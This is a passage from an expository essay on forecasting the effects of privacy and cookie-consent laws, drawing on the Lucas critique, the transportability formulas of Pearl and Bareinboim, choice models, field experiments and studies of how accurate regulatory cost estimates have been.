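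Heckman favours explicit models of behaviour, and says that forecasting the effects of untried policies is a problem analysts "have to solve daily". Someone advising a government on browser-level consent faces that problem and can't rely on simple comparisons, because there is no past experience to compare. An economist who prefers such comparisons could object that a model adds assumptions nobody can check, which has some force when evaluating policies that have already been tried.

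### Why behaviour can change with the rule

Economists had a version of this argument long before cookies. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), criticised the way economists used large statistical models to compare government policies. In simplified notation, such a model has the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $y$ describes the economy, $x$ is the policy, $\varepsilon$ is chance, and $\theta$ is a set of numbers for how strongly people respond. Economists estimated $\theta$ from past data, then used it to calculate what would happen under a different policy $x$. This works only if $\theta$ stays the same when the policy changes. Lucas argued that it usually won't, because $\theta$ summarises decisions that people made while expecting the old policy to continue.

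One of his examples is household spending. Suppose people spend a fraction $k$ of the income they expect to last and ignore temporary gains. An economist who sees only total income will measure the spending response as

$$k \times \frac{\text{variance of lasting income}}{\text{variance of lasting income} + \text{variance of temporary income}}$$

If $k$ is 0.9 and the two variances are equal, the measured response is 0.45. The economist then predicts that a permanent tax cut of £100 a year will raise yearly spending by £45. But people who expect the cut to last spend £90 of it. The 0.45 was accurate, but it came from data in which half the variation in income was temporary.

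A consent rate can mislead in the same way. Someone who wants to read one article may click "accept" to clear the screen, because the answer affects little else. The same person may think longer about an answer that applies to every website, so the rate measured on single websites may not predict how people would respond.

The argument probably applies more strongly to firms than to website visitors. Lucas allowed an exception for trivial problems in which people "can safely ignore the future", and dismissing a banner is close to that. But a firm deciding whether to rebuild its advertising system has to consider what fines it expects over several years. Johnson reports that ignoring some European privacy laws had been a workable strategy before the GDPR, and that the new law made firms think a penalty was more likely. Foreign firms sometimes complied better than European ones, perhaps because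 the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. So an estimate from 2018, when firms were still learning whether regulators would fine them, may not carry over to a country where firms have watched regulators issue fines for years.

Lucas himself acknowledged an important limit to his argument. He expected people to adapt slowly in most cases, so a model can forecast the near future well even if it is useless for comparing policies. Facebook's accurate forecast for a single quarter fits this, and is no reason to trust the company's view of a different law. Another limit is that the argument gives reason to think responses may change but doesn't establish by how much. A forecaster who cites Lucas to dismiss an estimate still needs some reason to think the change would be large.

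### Carrying an estimate to a different population

Sometimes the rule and the response stay the same and only the mix of people differs. The correction is then simple:

$$\text{effect in the new population} = \sum_{g} \text{effect in group } g \times \text{new share of group } g$$

In an invented example, a law requires a consent screen on which accepting takes one click and refusing takes three. Before the law, sites tracked everyone, so the effect is the share of visits on which people refuse:

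| Visitors | Refuse tracking | Share of visits, country studied | Share of visits, new country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 10% | 75% | 40% |
| Occasional | 30% | 25% | 60% |

In the country studied, the law stops tracking on 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30%, or 15% of visits. With the new country's shares, the figure is 0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 30%, or 22%. Copying the 15% would understate the effect by about a third.

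Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when such a transfer is legitimate. In their notation the formula is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

where $P$ refers to the population studied, $P^*$ to the new one, $z$ to the group and $y$ to the outcome. The term $do(x)$ means that someone imposes $x$, such as a new law, rather than merely observing it. The formula holds if, within each group, people in both places would respond to the law in the same way. Any other difference between the places must have no bearing on the response once the group is known. The groups must also depend on something that the law doesn't change. If occasional visitors leave because of the banner, their share after the law is too low to use as a weight, and a log that omits people who refuse makes this worse.

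Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers like to list the threats to a result but seldom state the assumptions that would justify applying it elsewhere. They suspect this is because clearly stated assumptions attract criticism. They propose drawing a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and extra marks show where two populations might differ. A set of rules then determines whether an estimate can transfer from one population to the other and what data that would require. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) extends the approach to a procedure for any such diagram.

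However, a person has to draw the diagram, and leaving out a mark means assuming that the two places are alike in that respect. Apple's prompt shows why that assumption is risky. Its question was the same everywhere, but the trackable share of traffic fell more than twice as far in the United States as in Indonesia. Adjusting the American figure for age or type of app might have closed some of the gap, but only if Indonesians of the same age, using the same kinds of app, respond as Americans do.

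Differences in population may also matter less than other differences, such as how strict the regulator is. Goldberg and colleagues found that recorded page views fell by 13.4% at smaller sites and 9.9% at larger ones. For a country where 80% of sites were small, the formula gives a fall of 12.7%, only a point more than their main estimate. The estimated fall was about five points larger under a strict regulator than under an average one.

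### Changing the consent screen

Now suppose the new country requires a "refuse" button as prominent as "accept". Regular visitors refuse 35% of the time and occasional visitors 50%. Tracking then stops on 44% of visits (0.40 × 35% + 0.60 × 50%), twice what the formula predicted.

Dividing the old data into finer groups, such as by age, phone and country of birth, would not help a forecaster, because every visitor saw the old screen.

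A small trial that showed the new screen to a few thousand visitors in the original country would measure the 35% and 50% rates. The average in that country would be about 39%, which the formula would adjust to 44% for the new country. The forecaster needs both the trial and the formula, because the trial measures responses to the new screen but doesn't account for the new population. The forecast still assumes that firms in the new country show the screen the law describes.

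### Models and experiments for untried rules

In lecture slides also called *Econometric Causality*, Heckman (2022) says that programme evaluation can address untried policies only through demonstration programmes, which put the policy into practice. The alternative is a model of choice, which treats each option as a bundle of features, estimates from past choices how much people care about each feature, and predicts how they will respond to a new bundle. In *Interview with James Heckman*, he credits the economists Richard Quandt and Daniel McFadden with teaching him that such models could forecast demand for goods nobody had experienced.

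A common form makes the chance of accepting

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bk)}}$$

where $k$ is the number of extra clicks needed to refuse. Suppose 40% of people accept when refusing takes no extra clicks and 69% accept when it takes two. These figures give an $a$ of about −0.4 and a $b$ of about 0.6. The model then predicts that 55% would accept with one extra click, a screen that nobody in the data has seen.

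The prediction assumes that each click has the same influence on the choice, and that people's preferences don't change when the law does. The first assumption is fairly safe between zero and two clicks and much less safe at ten. The model also can't be used to estimate the effect of a feature that never varied in the data, such as how many websites one answer covers if every screen covered only one. Farronato and colleagues therefore had to assume that, when one answer covered all websites, people would pick whatever suited them best overall.

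Researchers can also use models to estimate losses that don't appear in any log. Johnson reports that Janssen and colleagues used a model of demand for apps to argue that consumers lost out because the GDPR reduced innovation. Researchers using such a model have to assume what the missing apps would have been worth to people, and any error in the estimate of how many apps the law prevented also affects the estimate of the loss.

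Researchers can estimate how much people value rights that don't exist yet by offering them hypothetical choices. Johnson describes a survey of Polish students in which Sobolewski and Paliński put the combined value of four GDPR rights at €6.50 per person per month. The estimated value of being able to move one's data to another firm was negative, though too close to zero to mean much. Adding the values assumes that having one right doesn't make another less useful, but someone who can object to profiling may well care less about deletion.

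Field experiments measure real choices rather than hypothetical ones. In one that Johnson mentions, Godinho de Matos and Adjerid tested a GDPR-related marketing request, so they did not need a comparison country. The CNIL summarises the result as more selective data sharing and more consumer engagement. This is better evidence about customers than a survey, at least for the request those customers saw.

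An experiment on a few people may still not show what happens when a law covers everyone. If 1% of a newspaper's readers see a new consent screen, advertisers won't change their budgets. If every reader in Europe sees it, advertisers might move money to search engines, and the forecast range for publishers under browser-level consent depends heavily on whether they do. Experiments also tend to be short, while people may live with a law for decades. A sensible approach is to use an experiment to estimate how users respond, a model to estimate how firms and advertisers respond, and a range for whatever neither can determine.

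### How governments' cost forecasts have turned out

There are few forecasts about privacy laws, but researchers have checked many more forecasts of what environmental and workplace rules would cost. In *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared agencies' advance estimates for 28 rules with later studies. The agencies had overestimated total costs for 14 rules and underestimated them for only three.

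*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), an earlier version covering 25 rules, gives a fuller breakdown. A forecast counted as accurate if the later figure was within the forecast's margin of error or within 25% of the forecast.

| What the agency forecast | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity, such as tonnes of pollution avoided | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
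| Cost per unit | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

The two main American agencies, EPA (environment) and OSHA (workplace safety), overestimated unit costs about as often as they underestimated them. State and foreign agencies made half of the overestimates of unit costs. Estimates of total cost were wrong partly because agencies misjudged how much pollution there was or how many firms would obey the rules. California's $55 billion estimate has the same weakness, since most of it comes from an assumed number of firms.

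Harrington and colleagues also counted a cost forecast as too high if firms spent less because many of them ignored the rule. In those cases the public got less benefit than the agency had promised. Similarly, Britain's cookie rule was cheap in 2012 because sites could comply without giving people a real choice, and most visitors gained little privacy.

New technology was another cause. Pollution-control equipment typically removed about 95% of the sulphur from power-station smoke, while forecasters had assumed 80–85%. Harrington and colleagues add that delay can make a forecast look worse than it was. If industry protests, wins two more years and uses them to find a cheaper method, the original estimate may still have been about right for immediate action. Privacy laws often come with such a delay. British websites had a year's grace, and the GDPR allowed two years.

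Forecasts can be too high most of the time without being biased, as Simpson (2011) shows in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* Total cost is often the product of two uncertain numbers, the cost per firm and the number of firms. Occasionally both turn out large, and these cases pull the average above the typical result. In his simplest example, 59% of outcomes fall below the average, so a forecaster who correctly predicts the average will be too high 59% of the time.

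Averaging the ratio of forecast to outcome is also misleading. If a rule is equally likely to cost £50 million or £150 million, £100 million is an unbiased forecast. But it will be either twice the true cost or two-thirds of it, and those ratios average 1.33 rather than 1.

Simpson instead tested whether later costs rose in line with forecasts across 18 rules, and found no clear bias. The test is not very sensitive, since its margin of error runs from about 77p to £1.13 of later cost for each extra £1 forecast. His more useful finding is that individual forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times that cost.

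Industry forecasts have a worse record. Simpson cites a 1997 study by Hodges in which all 12 forecasts were too high and 11 were more than double the later cost. But researchers are more likely to study forecasts that were badly wrong, and the privacy cases probably have the same selection bias.

Later reviews looked more closely at why estimates were wrong. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For 10 of the rules, firms complied in ways the agency had not expected. Some paper mills made less bleached paper, so they needed less equipment to clean up after bleaching. The agency expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives to the new standard, but they rebuilt only 6%. Carmakers chose one approach for the whole company instead of deciding plant by plant, much as some global firms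 applied their GDPR settings everywhere.

Fraas and colleagues could not say whether the agency's cost forecasts were generally too high or too low, partly because they could judge the total cost of only three rules. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, reports from 34 comparisons across 24 rules a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. One large exception was a rule requiring biofuel in petrol and diesel. The price of the credits fuel companies used to comply at times implied a cost 15 times the EPA's estimate, though speculation may have raised the price.

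The errors in this record range from a fifth to 11 times the true cost, so they support a wide range around a privacy forecast much better than a fixed correction, such as halving any estimate that comes from industry. A fixed correction would also apply an error rate from power stations and paper mills to consent screens, which needs the same justification as carrying over any other estimate.

Measurement was also easier in the environmental reviews. Fraas and colleagues learned most about industries such as electricity, where plants report detailed data, and pollution rules don't usually stop that measurement. They recommend deciding what to measure, and how, when a rule is adopted. According to the Federal Reserve (2025), the White House budget office gave American agencies similar advice in 2017. For the GDPR, that would have meant recording what firms spent on data protection before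 the law applied. Most firms in the ICO's survey did not know how much they spent.
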